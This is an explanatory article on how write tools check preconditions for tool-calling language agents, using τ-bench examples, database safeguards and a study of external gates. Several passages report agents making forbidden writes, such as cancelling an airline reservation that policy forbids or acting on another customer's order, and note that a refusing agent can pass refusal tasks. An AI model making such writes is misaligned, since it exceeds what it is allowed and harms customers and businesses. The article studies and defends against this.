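# Precondition checks on write actions by tool-calling language agents, and why agents still attempt invalid writes

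## Write tools, preconditions and how agents are tested

A language agent is a large language model that acts on other software as well as producing text. It acts through tools, which are ordinary functions that programmers make available to the model. In customer service, the setting for most research on the subject, an agent may chat with a customer, look up an order, and then cancel it or send a refund. Such changes are legitimate only under certain conditions. For example, a shop cannot cancel an order that has already left the warehouse, and nobody should be able to cancel a stranger's order. Software can test these conditions just before a record changes, and programmers have built such tests into databases and web shops for decades. Language agents need these tests too, because an agent may propose a forbidden change even when its instructions forbid it.

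The model accesses the database only through tools. To call one, it writes the tool's name and arguments, such as `cancel_pending_order` with an order number and the reason "no longer needed". A program around the model runs the tool and adds the returned text to the conversation. The model reads this text, which may be the updated order or an error message, before choosing its next step. A read tool only returns information, such as the details of an order, while a write tool changes a stored record when its call succeeds.

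The model gets information about its tools from tool descriptions and the policy. Each description gives a tool's purpose and arguments. The policy is the written set of rules for the whole job, and it usually sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message. Tool descriptions often repeat parts of the policy. The model is not given the code behind the tools, so it cannot determine from the policy which rules the code also checks.

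A precondition is a condition that must hold before a write may run. If a shop accepts returns only of delivered orders, its return tool has the precondition "the order's status is delivered", and a call to return a pending order is an invalid write. A proposed write that breaks any other policy rule is also invalid. Both count as invalid writes whether the tool executes or rejects them.

The idea of a precondition comes from program verification, where Tony Hoare introduced statements of the form "if P holds before this code runs, Q holds after it" in 1969. Research on automated planning describes actions similarly, by what must be true beforehand and what the action makes true. Hoare's formula guarantees nothing about a run that starts with P false. This case matters for agents because they can issue a call even when its precondition is false.

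### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on invalid writes comes from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test environment launched in June 2024 by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), kept the retail and airline settings and added one for a telephone company.

Each setting, or domain, is a small artificial business with a database, a set of Python functions that serve as the agent's tools, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. It works from a script that the agent cannot see, and it reveals its wishes in the course of the chat. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the records, apply the policy and make the right writes. Barres and colleagues give the sizes of the three domains:

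| Domain | Records | Write tools | Read tools | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 7 | 6 | 115 |
| Airline | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 6 | 6 | 50 |
| Telecom | 5 plans, 9 lines, 4 customers | 6 | 7 | 114 |

In the telecom domain, the simulated customer has another 30 tools for operating a mock phone, and the agent must talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. A program generated candidate tasks by combining small faults in 2,285 ways, and Barres and colleagues drew the 114 tasks from these.

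They describe the environment as a transition function. For a single tool call by the agent it comes down to this:

T(s, a) = (s′, o)

Here s is the database before the call, a is the call with its arguments, s′ is the database after the call and o is the returned text. (The full version also includes the conversation and the customer's phone in the state.) A read tool leaves the database unchanged, so s′ = s, while a successful write changes it. Some write tools contain an in-tool check, which is code that tests a precondition before writing. If the test fails, s′ = s and o is an error message. Without the check, the same invalid call changes the database and returns the same kind of text as a valid call.

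τ-bench has both cases side by side. Its creators state that the tools check some of the policy's restrictions and leave others to the agent. A booking call that names a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. Baggage works differently. The policy sets a free allowance according to the customer's membership level and cabin, but the agent itself works out how many bags are chargeable and passes that number as an argument. The tool bills whatever number it receives. τ-bench's tools thus lie somewhere between self-enforcing ones, which refuse every call their policy forbids, and permissive ones, which execute any well-formed call.

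### Final-state scoring

τ-bench scores an agent on the database it leaves behind and the messages it sends. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to models from many providers and runs the airline tasks continuously, describes the procedure on its *τ²-Bench* page. A checker replays the tool calls of a reference solution on a fresh copy of the database, then compares a hash of the result, a short fingerprint of the data, with a hash of the agent's database. It also searches the agent's messages for any text the task requires, such as a refund amount. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the score is their product, so an agent gets no partial credit. In one run, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly downgraded five business-class reservations but scored zero because it told the customer that the saving was $14,965 instead of $23,553.

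Final-state scoring requires each task to have one correct final database, so the task writers try to word the customer's script so that only one outcome is permissible. The method takes little compute, needs no second model as a judge, and is unaffected by differences in phrasing or in the order of lookups. Telecom tasks use a looser variant, in which small test functions check the end state, such as whether the phone has service.

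τ-bench's creators call a match with the correct database necessary for success but not sufficient. The policy tells the agent to obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before a write, for example, and an agent that skips this step can still finish with the right records. Tasks in which the right answer is to refuse have an even wider gap. The reference solution for such a task contains no writes, so, as OpenRouter points out, an agent that stonewalled every customer would pass it. Its task data do include the sentence "agent should refuse the cancellation", but nothing in the scoring reads it. Final-state scoring is also blind to attempts. A forbidden call that an in-tool check turns down leaves the database as it was, and an agent can make several of them, correct itself and still receive full marks.

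Almost everything the method detects is a write. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared runs on the original τ-bench tasks with successful reference runs and measured the differences in the number of write calls and in the number of read calls. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in writes was associated with 96% lower odds of success, and each additional mismatch in reads with 19% lower odds. Writes made up only 14 to 18% of all steps. Part of this difference comes from the scoring rule, because an unnecessary read cannot change the database, while an unnecessary write that succeeds nearly always does.

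### Repeated runs and pass^k

A single run is weak evidence of how dependable an agent is. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance, which the policy forbids. OpenRouter documents two runs of this task with the same model, GPT-4o mini. The agent cited the 24-hour rule and refused in one run, but in the other it looked up the reservation, which contained all the disqualifying facts, and cancelled it.

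τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that all of k independent runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that consist only of successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a task has 3 successes in 5 runs and k = 2, there are 10 possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in 3 of those pairs, so the estimate is 0.3. Squaring the success rate of 3/5 would give 0.36, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in a measured rate inflates its square. Coding benchmarks often report a more lenient measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It is 0.9 for the same five runs and k = 2.

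With k = 1, the measure is the ordinary success rate. How fast it falls as k rises depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest stays at 50% for every k, while one that solves each task half the time falls from 50% at k = 1 to about 6% at k = 4. The first results, from 2024, looked more like the second pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks at k = 1 but only about 25% at k = 8. It solved about 35% of airline tasks at k = 1. The figure at high k is more informative for a business that handles the same request thousands of times, but many later studies report only k = 1.

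### The corrected task sets

Some of the early failures were not the agents' fault. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task and found errors that limited the attainable score to roughly 70% on airline and 92% on retail. Several answer keys contained invalid writes. In one airline task, the key included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows that only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and this customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the policy sent no certificate and failed because its final database did not match the key's. Another key included a charge for a bag within the customer's free allowance, a limit the baggage tool does not check.

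Other tasks were too vague. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions under-specified. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card", when the answer key accepted only one of them. A third fault was that some keys accepted only one outcome where the policy allowed several. One airline key expected the agent to refuse a flight change on a basic economy ticket. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin, which the policy permits, and then changed the flight. The upgrade met the precondition for the flight change, a route the key's writer had not anticipated.

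The corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, raised airline scores. Without added safeguards, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort went from 45.3% to 78.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1%. On retail, the same models gained 4 and 9 percentage points. The revision also spelled out the customers' instructions more fully, so some of the gain probably comes from less guesswork. Still, any count of policy violations that relies on the original airline keys should be rechecked.

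The faults had carried over into τ²-bench, so Amazon, where Cuadron and colleagues work, also produced a τ²-Bench Verified. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* release of March 2026 adopted many of those corrections. Sierra's *τ-Bench* page reports more than 75 fixes in total, including the removal of wrong expected actions and impossible constraints. Princeton University dropped the bad tasks instead. Its *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and its main results use the other 26. A model's "airline score" can therefore be based on at least three different sets of tasks.

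The simulated customer also makes mistakes, which better answer keys don't fix. Annotators working for Barres and colleagues read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and found that the customer had made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. The choice of model for the customer also affects scores, so comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons between studies. GPT-4.1 solved 56% of airline tasks in the tests by Barres and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 as the customer, and 47.8% in OpenRouter's, which use corrected tasks and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer.

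### Scores in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's airline ranking of 22 October 2026 with 80.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 68.0%, and the old GPT-4o 43.8%. Two weeks later, OpenRouter's *Benchmarks* overview covered 142 models on this test and listed a best score of 80.0%. The order at the top means little, because the first thirty models in the October ranking were within 4.3 points of each other and one model's score commonly varies by two or three points between runs. The result is similar on Princeton's 26 tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79.5%, according to the university's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

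Sierra says that leading models routinely pass 80% at k = 1 on the three older domains combined. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* entry lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. OpenRouter sees room for improvement because the top models still fail about one airline task in five. Some of those failures come from the scoring. For example, an agent that gives a saving as "$23,552.50" fails a task whose checker searches for "23553".

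Scores fell again with the harder banking domain added in the March 2026 release, where the agent has to search 698 documents for the rules. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, solved 25.5% of the tasks at k = 1 and 9.3% at k = 4. Giving the agent exactly the documents it needed raised the success rate at k = 1 only to about 40%.

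## How a write tool checks a call before changing a record

In τ-bench's shop, an agent exchanges items from a delivered order with the write tool `exchange_delivered_order_items`. The model supplies four arguments: the order number, the items going back, the replacement items and the payment method for any price difference. The program around the model supplies the database. In condensed form, the Python code that the benchmark's creators published in 2024 does the following:

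```
exchange(order_id, old_items, new_items, payment_id):
  require order_id exists
      else "order not found"
  require order.status == "delivered"
      else "non-delivered order cannot be exchanged"
  require the order contains all old_items
      else "[item] not found"
  require as many new_items as old_items
      else "the number of items to be exchanged should match"
  for each pair (old, new):
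      require new is a variant of old's product, and available
          else "new item [item] not found or available"
      difference += catalogue price of new - price paid for old
  require payment_id is in the profile of the order's owner
      else "payment method not found"
  require payment_id is not a gift card, or its balance >= difference
      else "insufficient gift card balance to pay for the price difference"
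```

  order.status = "exchange requested"
  store items, payment method and difference in the order
  return the order
```

Each `require` line is a check inside the tool. If its condition is false, the tool stops at that line and returns "Error:" followed by the text after `else`. τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues recommend over the original, includes code fixes, so its details can differ.

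Suppose a customer called Mara has two orders. A17 has arrived and contains a blue shirt in size M, for which she paid $40. B20 is still pending and contains the same shirt. The catalogue has the shirt in size L for $46, and it also has boots. Mara's profile lists a credit card and a gift card with $5 on it. The tool handles four calls as follows, each on a fresh copy of these records:

| Order | Exchange | Payment | Result |
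|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | shirt M for shirt L | credit card | Succeeds with a difference of $6; the status becomes "exchange requested" |
| B20 | shirt M for shirt L | credit card | "non-delivered order cannot be exchanged" |
| A17 | shirt M for boots | credit card | "new item [boots] not found or available" |
| A17 | shirt M for shirt L | gift card | "insufficient gift card balance to pay for the price difference" |

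The tool reports only the first failure. If the agent tries to swap the shirt in B20 for boots, the error mentions delivery but not the boots. The catalogue error is the same whether the replacement doesn't exist, belongs to another product or is out of stock, so the agent needs a read call to find out which.

This code enforces most of the exchange policy that Barres and colleagues print. It checks that the order has been delivered, that the replacement is the same product and is available, and the gift card balance. It doesn't enforce the rule that the agent must remind the customer to confirm that the list of items is complete, which code cannot verify from the order. The policy also requires the replacement to be a different option of the product, but the tool never compares the old item with the new one, so it would exchange a blue shirt in size M for an identical shirt.

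### Status

A status check compares a stored field with the values that permit the write. An exchange requires status(order) = "delivered", so the call on B20 fails the check. The retail cancellation tool instead requires "pending" and one of two accepted reasons. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) use such a cancellation tool as their example of a self-enforcing tool in *Reason Less, Verify More*.

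Commercial interfaces have the same kind of check. Revolut's *Cancel an order* (2024), part of the payment company's instructions for merchants, lists two states in which an order can be cancelled: `pending`, where the order has no successful payment, and `authorised`, where the customer has paid but the merchant has not yet collected the money. An order in any other state, such as `processing` or `completed`, fails the precondition.

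fabric's *Cancel order* describes the errors for a similar call in the company's order-management software. An order with the wrong status produces the code `ORDER_CANCELLATION_INVALID` and a message naming the two statuses that would have been acceptable. An unknown order number produces `ORDER_NOT_FOUND`. A program can branch on these codes without interpreting a sentence, while τ-bench's tools return only sentences.

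Each shop decides which values to permit, so a programmer cannot copy them from another shop. For example, fabric accepts return requests for orders that have shipped but not arrived, while τ-bench's return tool rejects them. fabric also checks the status of each line in an order. τ-bench has one status for the whole order, which is simpler but blocks some reasonable requests. Once Mara requests an exchange for one item in A17, the order's status is no longer "delivered", so she cannot return another item from it.

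### Ownership

The exchange tool checks that the payment method belongs to the person who owns the order. If the agent sends Mara's order number with another customer's credit card, the tool responds with "payment method not found". The return tool is stricter and accepts only the original payment method or a gift card in the owner's profile.

Neither tool checks whether the order belongs to the customer in the chat. A tool that receives only an order number can look up the owner's user ID in the order record, but it cannot compare that ID with the customer's, because neither its arguments nor the database identifies the person in the conversation.

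Suppose Mara asks for a change to order C31, which belongs to Jonas. The agent can look up C31 with a read tool that needs only the order number, and the result includes the ID of the payment method Jonas used. An exchange call with C31 and that payment ID then passes every check. A forbidden cancellation is even easier, since the cancellation tool takes only an order number and a reason.

The retail policy covers this case by requiring the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, and to refuse requests about other people's accounts. Only the agent enforces this rule. Reddy and colleagues treat the retail domain as self-enforcing, which is accurate for order status but not for order ownership. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that 188 of 611 write calls (30.8%) by the open-weight model gemma-4-26B on τ²-bench retail violated some policy clause.

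*SOPBench* (2025), another benchmark for agents that follow written procedures, states the missing condition explicitly. The user whose name accompanies the request must have placed the order. A tool that takes a user name as an argument can compare it with the owner in the order record. But if the model fills in the name, the check depends on the model choosing the right one. An agent that has just read Jonas's order could pass "Jonas" and satisfy the check even if someone else made the request.

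In a sounder design, the program around the model stores the user ID when the customer logs in and passes it to every tool, and the tool requires order.user_id = session.user_id. The model can then choose the order but not the customer. The check now depends on the login, which is weak in τ-bench because anyone who knows Mara's email address can impersonate her.

Salesforce's *General Best Practices* describes a commercial version, in which every tool call runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection. If that user is the customer, those permissions are enough to establish that the record belongs to them. But an employee's permissions may cover thousands of accounts, so the tool also needs the identity of the customer the employee's agent is serving.

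### Uniqueness

Some writes are allowed only once. The predicate for a return might be count(returns for this order) = 0, checked against the table of earlier returns. τ-bench's retail tools don't keep such a count, but they get most of the same effect by checking the order's status. The first exchange changes the status of A17 to "exchange requested", so a second call with the same arguments fails the "delivered" test. This protects the record, but the error is misleading because the parcel did arrive and the call failed due to the earlier exchange. Similarly, changing the items in a pending order sets its status to "pending (item modified)", which prevents a second modification.

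DoorDash, the delivery company, accepts only one return request per order, according to its *Merchant Order Returns*. Another request for the same order gets error 409, "Duplicate return request", so the merchant must collect all the items before making the call. If the customer brings back another item later, the merchant has to handle it outside the interface.

Refunds need a different predicate where a shop allows several partial ones. Here the total matters:

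already refunded + new refund ≤ amount paid

A second refund of $60 on a $100 order fails this check, although one of $40 would pass. Sitecore's *1. Ordering* documents similar limits in the company's commerce software, where a refund cannot exceed the order total or the refund amount of the return it belongs to. BursaGB, a small vendor, limits quantities in the same way, with an error code for cancelling more units than remain cancellable on an order line.

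Uniqueness also applies to newly created records. If a merchant creates an order through Revolut's interface with a customer's email address but no customer ID, Revolut creates a new customer record even if one with the same details exists. Revolut advises merchants to search for the customer first. If an agent skips the search and the customer already has a record, the call creates a duplicate without returning an error.

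### Catalogue membership

For an exchange, the replacement must exist, be available and be a variant of the same product. In symbols:

new ∈ variants(product(old)) and available(new)

The tool uses the old item in the order to look up the product, then reads that product's list of variants. The boots in the third call are in the catalogue but not in the shirt's list, so the call fails.

A similar check confirms that the items being exchanged are in the order. τ-bench counts repetitions, so an agent cannot exchange two shirts when the customer bought one. DoorDash refuses a return if the items do not belong to the order or the quantities exceed those purchased. In Oracle's *Exchange products*, written for service staff, the limit is the quantity still available for return after earlier returns. Oracle's screen shows the "Exchange Items" button even when nothing is exchangeable, and clicking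 it brings up a message explaining this. Similarly, a language agent has the exchange tool available for every order and learns from a lookup or an error that an exchange isn't possible.

τ-bench marks each variant as either available or unavailable. The exchange tool does not reduce a stock count or reserve the shirt, so two successful calls could promise the last one to two customers. Radial's *The Order Modification Process*, part of a set of instructions for a fulfilment service, describes stricter stock handling. Radial reserves inventory for each item when a customer places an order, so the stock remains available for that order.

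### Which checks the retail tools contain

The published code of τ-bench's seven retail write tools gives this coverage:

| Write tool | Status | Ownership | Uniqueness | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel_pending_order` | pending | none | through status | not applicable |
| `modify_pending_order_items` | pending | payment method only | through status | yes |
| `modify_pending_order_payment` | pending | payment method only | through payment history | not applicable |
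| `modify_pending_order_address` | pending | none | none | not applicable |
| `exchange_delivered_order_items` | delivered | payment method only | through status | yes |
| `return_delivered_order_items` | delivered | payment method only | through status | items in the order |
| `modify_user_address` | not applicable | none | none | not applicable |

"Payment method only" means the payment method must belong to the order's owner. No tool in the table compares the order's owner with the customer in the chat. The address tools allow repeated changes, which is reasonable because a customer may correct an address twice. Changing the address in a user's profile requires only that the user exists.

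DoorDash's production interface also omits some checks by design. It checks items, quantities and duplicates but leaves the merchant to enforce the return window. If the merchant accepts returns for 30 days and the agent submits one on day 45, the call to DoorDash succeeds unless the merchant's own software stops it.

### Reading the facts and changing the record

A check is only as reliable as its data. The exchange tool takes the order number from the model but reads the status, the owner and the prices from the database. If the model also supplied the status, an agent that wrongly believed B20 had arrived would pass "delivered" as the status, and the check would accept the mistake. The airline baggage tool has this weakness. For the same reason, the external gate that Yu and colleagues built takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims.

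The tool should also finish all checks before it changes anything. τ-bench's exchange tool modifies the order only after the last check. Suppose a tool instead checked and exchanged one item before checking the next. If the second replacement were out of stock, the tool would return an error after it had already recorded the first exchange. An agent that took the error to mean "nothing happened" would then proceed with incorrect information about the order.

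Even if a tool runs every check before it starts writing, a crash can interrupt a write that changes several records. When τ-bench's cancellation tool cancels an order paid for by gift card, it adds the money to the card's balance and then sets the order's status to "cancelled". A crash between these steps would leave the customer with both a refund and an order that is still active. The benchmark keeps its data in memory and has no protection against this. A real shop would put both changes in a database transaction, which is a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all.

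However, a transaction covers only its own database, so the shop cannot undo a card refund by rolling back its tables once the bank has processed it. A common solution is to record "refund requested" in the same transaction as the return and let a separate program contact the payment company afterwards. DoorDash's interface also handles refunds in two stages. It answers a valid return request with code 202 and the status `QUEUED`, meaning that DoorDash has accepted the request but not completed it. After approval, the refund typically arrives at once for DoorDash credit and within one to three business days for a card. An agent that takes the `QUEUED` reply to mean the refund has been paid would misinform the customer.

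### Changes between check and write

The retail policy tells the agent to check an order's status before an exchange or return. The agent then has to explain the change and wait for the customer's confirmation, which may take minutes, and the record can change in the meantime. A check inside the tool catches most such changes because it reads the status again. A much shorter gap remains within the tool itself, between its read and its write. In this example, a cancellation tool and a warehouse program work on the same order:

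| Step | Cancellation tool | Warehouse program | Stored status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads "pending" | | pending |
| 2 | | reads "pending" | pending |
| 3 | | sends the parcel, writes "shipped" | shipped |
| 4 | refunds the customer, writes "cancelled" | | cancelled |

Both programs checked the status correctly, but the customer still ends up with both the parcel and the money. This is a race condition, specifically a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Putting each program's steps in a transaction does not always prevent this, because at the default isolation level of several widely used databases, two transactions may both read the old status before either writes.

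One remedy is to make the test part of the write:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'B20' AND status = 'pending'
```

The database tests the condition and changes the row as one indivisible step. The tool then checks how many rows changed. If none did, the order was no longer pending, and the tool returns an error. The refund should be in the same transaction, so that it takes effect only if the status change does.

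This statement detects a changed status but not other changes to the order. Suppose Mara confirms the cancellation of an order with one shirt, and her partner adds a coat to it from another device before the agent makes the call. The status is still "pending", so the write would cancel the coat too. A version number prevents this. It goes up by one with every change to the order, the read tool returns it, and the write applies only if it is still the same. If the agent read version 7 and the coat made it version 8, the write changes no rows, and the agent has to read the order again and ask Mara about its new contents. This check occasionally refuses a valid write, because a harmless change, such as a corrected phone number, also increases the version number.

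If a basket changes after the caller reads it but before checkout, BursaGB's interface returns error code -20 with an instruction to fetch the basket again before retrying.

Comparing versions can't prevent duplicate records, because a new record has no earlier version. If a customer opens two chats about the same return, two agents might each search for an existing return, find none and create one. Searching first, as Revolut recommends for customer records, prevents duplicates only if nobody else creates the record between the search and the write. A uniqueness constraint, which is a rule in the database itself, prevents the duplicate even then. For instance, the rule might be that no two rows in the table of returns may have the same order number. The database enforces it during the insertion, so one of the two insertions must fail, however close together they are.

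Such a constraint applies to every program that writes to the table, including a new agent whose programmers forgot the check. It also has to match how the business works. Requiring every customer record to have its own email address would rule out couples who share one. For partial refunds, where an order can legitimately have several rows, the shop can keep a running total in the order and update it only if refunded + new refund ≤ amount paid. Two simultaneous refunds of $60 on a $100 order would both pass a separate lookup, but with the conditional update the second fails because the total is already $60.

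A third approach is to lock the record during the change. Radial requires a customer service agent to place a hold on an order before modifying it. Hold requests fail once Radial has released an item for fulfilment, so the order's status is checked before anyone edits it. Locks suit changes that take a few minutes, but if a customer leaves the chat, the agent's lock can block the order until it expires.

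None of these methods controls events outside the database. Vipps, a Norwegian payment app, lets a merchant cancel a payment the customer has not yet confirmed, but warns that the cancellation may fail because the customer may be acting in the app at that moment. Once the customer has started the bank's security check, the merchant can no longer cancel in this way. The merchant's software has to read the payment state in the reply to learn whether the cancellation succeeded.

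τ-bench's retail and airline tasks contain no such races, because nobody but the agent changes the database. An order's status can change between a lookup and a write only through the agent's own earlier write. A high score therefore gives no information about how a tool would behave in a busy shop.

### Retries and idempotency keys

A network connection can fail after the server has carried out a write but before the reply arrives. The caller cannot distinguish this from a request that never reached the server. If the write was a refund, the caller risks issuing it twice by retrying, or not at all by giving up.

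Retrying is safe when the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. Setting a status to "cancelled" is idempotent, while adding $40 to a gift card is not. An idempotency key makes the second kind of operation safe to retry:

1. The caller generates a random key for the intended refund and sends it with the request.
2. The server stores the key in a table with a uniqueness constraint, in the same transaction as the refund, together with the reply.
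3. If a request with the same key arrives again, the server makes no second refund and returns the stored reply.
4. If the key arrives with different arguments, the server should return an error, because the caller has reused the key for another request.

The key and the refund must take effect together. If the server stored the key first and then crashed, a retry would get the response for a refund that never happened. If it issued the refund first and crashed before storing the key, a retry could issue a second refund.

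DoorDash's limit of one return per order provides some of the same protection. A merchant who never received the first reply can send the request again and will get error 409 if the first request arrived. But the merchant will get the same error if a colleague has already submitted a different return for that order. An idempotency key distinguishes the two cases, since only a retry has the original key.

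With a language agent, both the surrounding program and the model can retry a call. When the program resends a call after a timeout, it can reuse the same idempotency key. When the model receives a timeout message and writes a new call, the program may treat it as a new request and generate a new key, which the server will accept. A check on the record, such as one return per order or a maximum refund total, still blocks the repeated call if it would break the rule, but two identical partial refunds within the limit would both pass. To prevent the second refund, the program has to recognise that the new call repeats an earlier one with an unknown outcome, and look up that outcome before sending the new call.

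### Tool annotations

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, put downloads of its main development kits at nearly half a billion a month. The protocol lets the provider of a tool attach four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour. A March 2026 post on the blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains them and their defaults:

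| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by the agent's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy data, not merely add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
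| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with external entities | true | Treat its output with suspicion |

By default, a tool without hints counts as a destructive write tool that is unsafe to repeat. The hints are most commonly used to decide when a person has to approve a call. They "aren't enforcement," according to the post, so a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. The specification therefore requires the receiving software to distrust hints unless it already trusts the server.

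Even an accurate hint cannot replace a precondition, because it describes the tool, not the particular call. The exchange tool would have the same four hint values for A17, which has arrived, and for B20, which has not. And if a provider wrongly marks a refund tool as idempotent (safe to repeat), the agent's software may retry after a timeout and pay the customer twice, unless the server prevents this with an idempotency key or a limit.

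The July 2026 release also affects ownership checks. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe a protocol core without sessions, so a server cannot use a protocol session to keep track of which customer logged in. An order number alone identifies only the order's owner, so the server must get the requesting customer's identity from each request, for example from its authorisation data, or from storage that the server maintains itself.

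## What happens when the tool accepts forbidden calls

Suppose Mara also bought an economy plane ticket last week, without insurance, and now wants a refund because her plans have changed. Under the airline policy that Barres and colleagues print, an agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer has not flown any part of it and at least one of four conditions holds: the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Mara's reservation meets none of the four, so the agent should refuse. But if it calls `cancel_reservation` anyway, the tool checks only that the reservation exists and then cancels it.

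The shop's cancellation tool treats a forbidden request differently. Mara's order A17 has already arrived, so it can no longer be cancelled:

| | Airline: `cancel_reservation` | Retail: `cancel_pending_order` |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's record | Economy, no insurance, booked last week | Order A17, delivered |
| Does the policy allow it? | No | No |
| The tool checks | That the reservation exists | That the order exists and is pending, and that the reason is acceptable |
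| Returned text | The reservation, now with status "cancelled" | "non-pending order cannot be cancelled" |
| Stored record | Changed | Unchanged |

The airline tool is therefore permissive about cancellations, while the retail tool is self-enforcing, at least for the order's status.

Cancelling Mara's flight is a silent violation because the forbidden write succeeds and the returned text doesn't indicate that the call was wrong. The agent has no tool for reinstating a reservation, so under final-state scoring one such call usually makes the run fail. The retail error uses up only one step, after which the agent can tell Mara that the order has already arrived and offer a return.

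The airline policy warns the agent that "the API does not check that cancellation rules are met" and tells it to confirm that they are met before the call. The airline policy has a similar warning for flight changes, and the telecom policy has one for payment requests, because that tool will bill a customer even if nothing is overdue. An agent that cancels Mara's flight has been given both the rule and the warning, and it could have looked up the booking date.

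### Four gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested how much of this damage a simple check can prevent. Their agent was GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 played the customer, and both ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The agent attempted each of the corrected version's 50 airline tasks five times and succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

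That 78% includes more than forbidden writes. An agent that books the wrong flight, or refuses a change the policy allows, also leaves a wrong database without causing an error. The figure is therefore roughly an upper limit on the share of failures that come from silent violations.

Repeating the run does little to help. GPT-4o mini succeeded in all five runs on only 4 of the 50 tasks, so its other successes came on tasks that it also failed at least once. A benchmark can count the successful runs afterwards, but a business handles each request once and has no reason to retry if the failure is silent.

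The study's remedy was four gates, which are checks outside the tools that inspect each proposed write and allow or refuse it. Each gate is a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and the current database. It calls no model, changes no record and has no access to the answer key. One gate refuses cancellations that break the rules above. Another compares baggage changes with the customer's free allowance, and a third refuses any change in the number of passengers, which the policy never permits. The last refuses writes to any record the agent has not yet read in the conversation.

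When a gate rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, so a bug in the gate doesn't block legitimate work, but it can let a forbidden write through.

The researchers also had to remove refused calls from the record before scoring. The benchmark replays the agent's calls on a fresh database, which has no gates, so a refused cancellation would have taken effect during the replay.

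With the gates, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 105 of 250 runs (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, Reddy and colleagues resampled the 50 tasks with replacement 20,000 times and recalculated the gain each time. The middle 95% of these gains lay between 4.0 and 21.2 points.

They then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task. Success rose from 231 to 323 of 750 runs, or from 30.8% to 43.1%. This gain of 12.3 points is almost identical to the first, so it is unlikely to come from a lucky set of runs. Its interval, from 4.1 to 21.3 points, is as wide as before despite three times as many runs. It is wide mainly because there are only 50 tasks, and more runs of the same tasks cannot reduce that part of the uncertainty.

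Reliability improved more than average success did:

| GPT-4o mini, airline | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^k without gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| pass^k with four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

With five runs per task, pass^5 is the share of tasks that succeeded in every run. The number of such tasks rose from 4 to 13. A gate has this effect because it blocks a forbidden call every time, while the model makes that call only in some runs. On tasks where the database should stay unchanged, blocking the wrong write can be enough to pass, even if the agent does nothing else useful.

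### Where the gain came from

A gate can change a run only by refusing a call. If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear in the tasks where they refused something. Reddy and colleagues therefore split the tasks according to whether any gate refused a call in the gated runs. They did the same for GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model, which they tested with the same four gates and five runs per task:

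| Model | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26 with a refusal | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | +19.2 | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24 without | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | +5.0 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18 with a refusal | 30 of 90 (33.3%) | 60 of 90 (66.7%) | +33.3 | +12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32 without | 123 of 160 (76.9%) | 119 of 160 (74.4%) | −2.5 | −1.6 |

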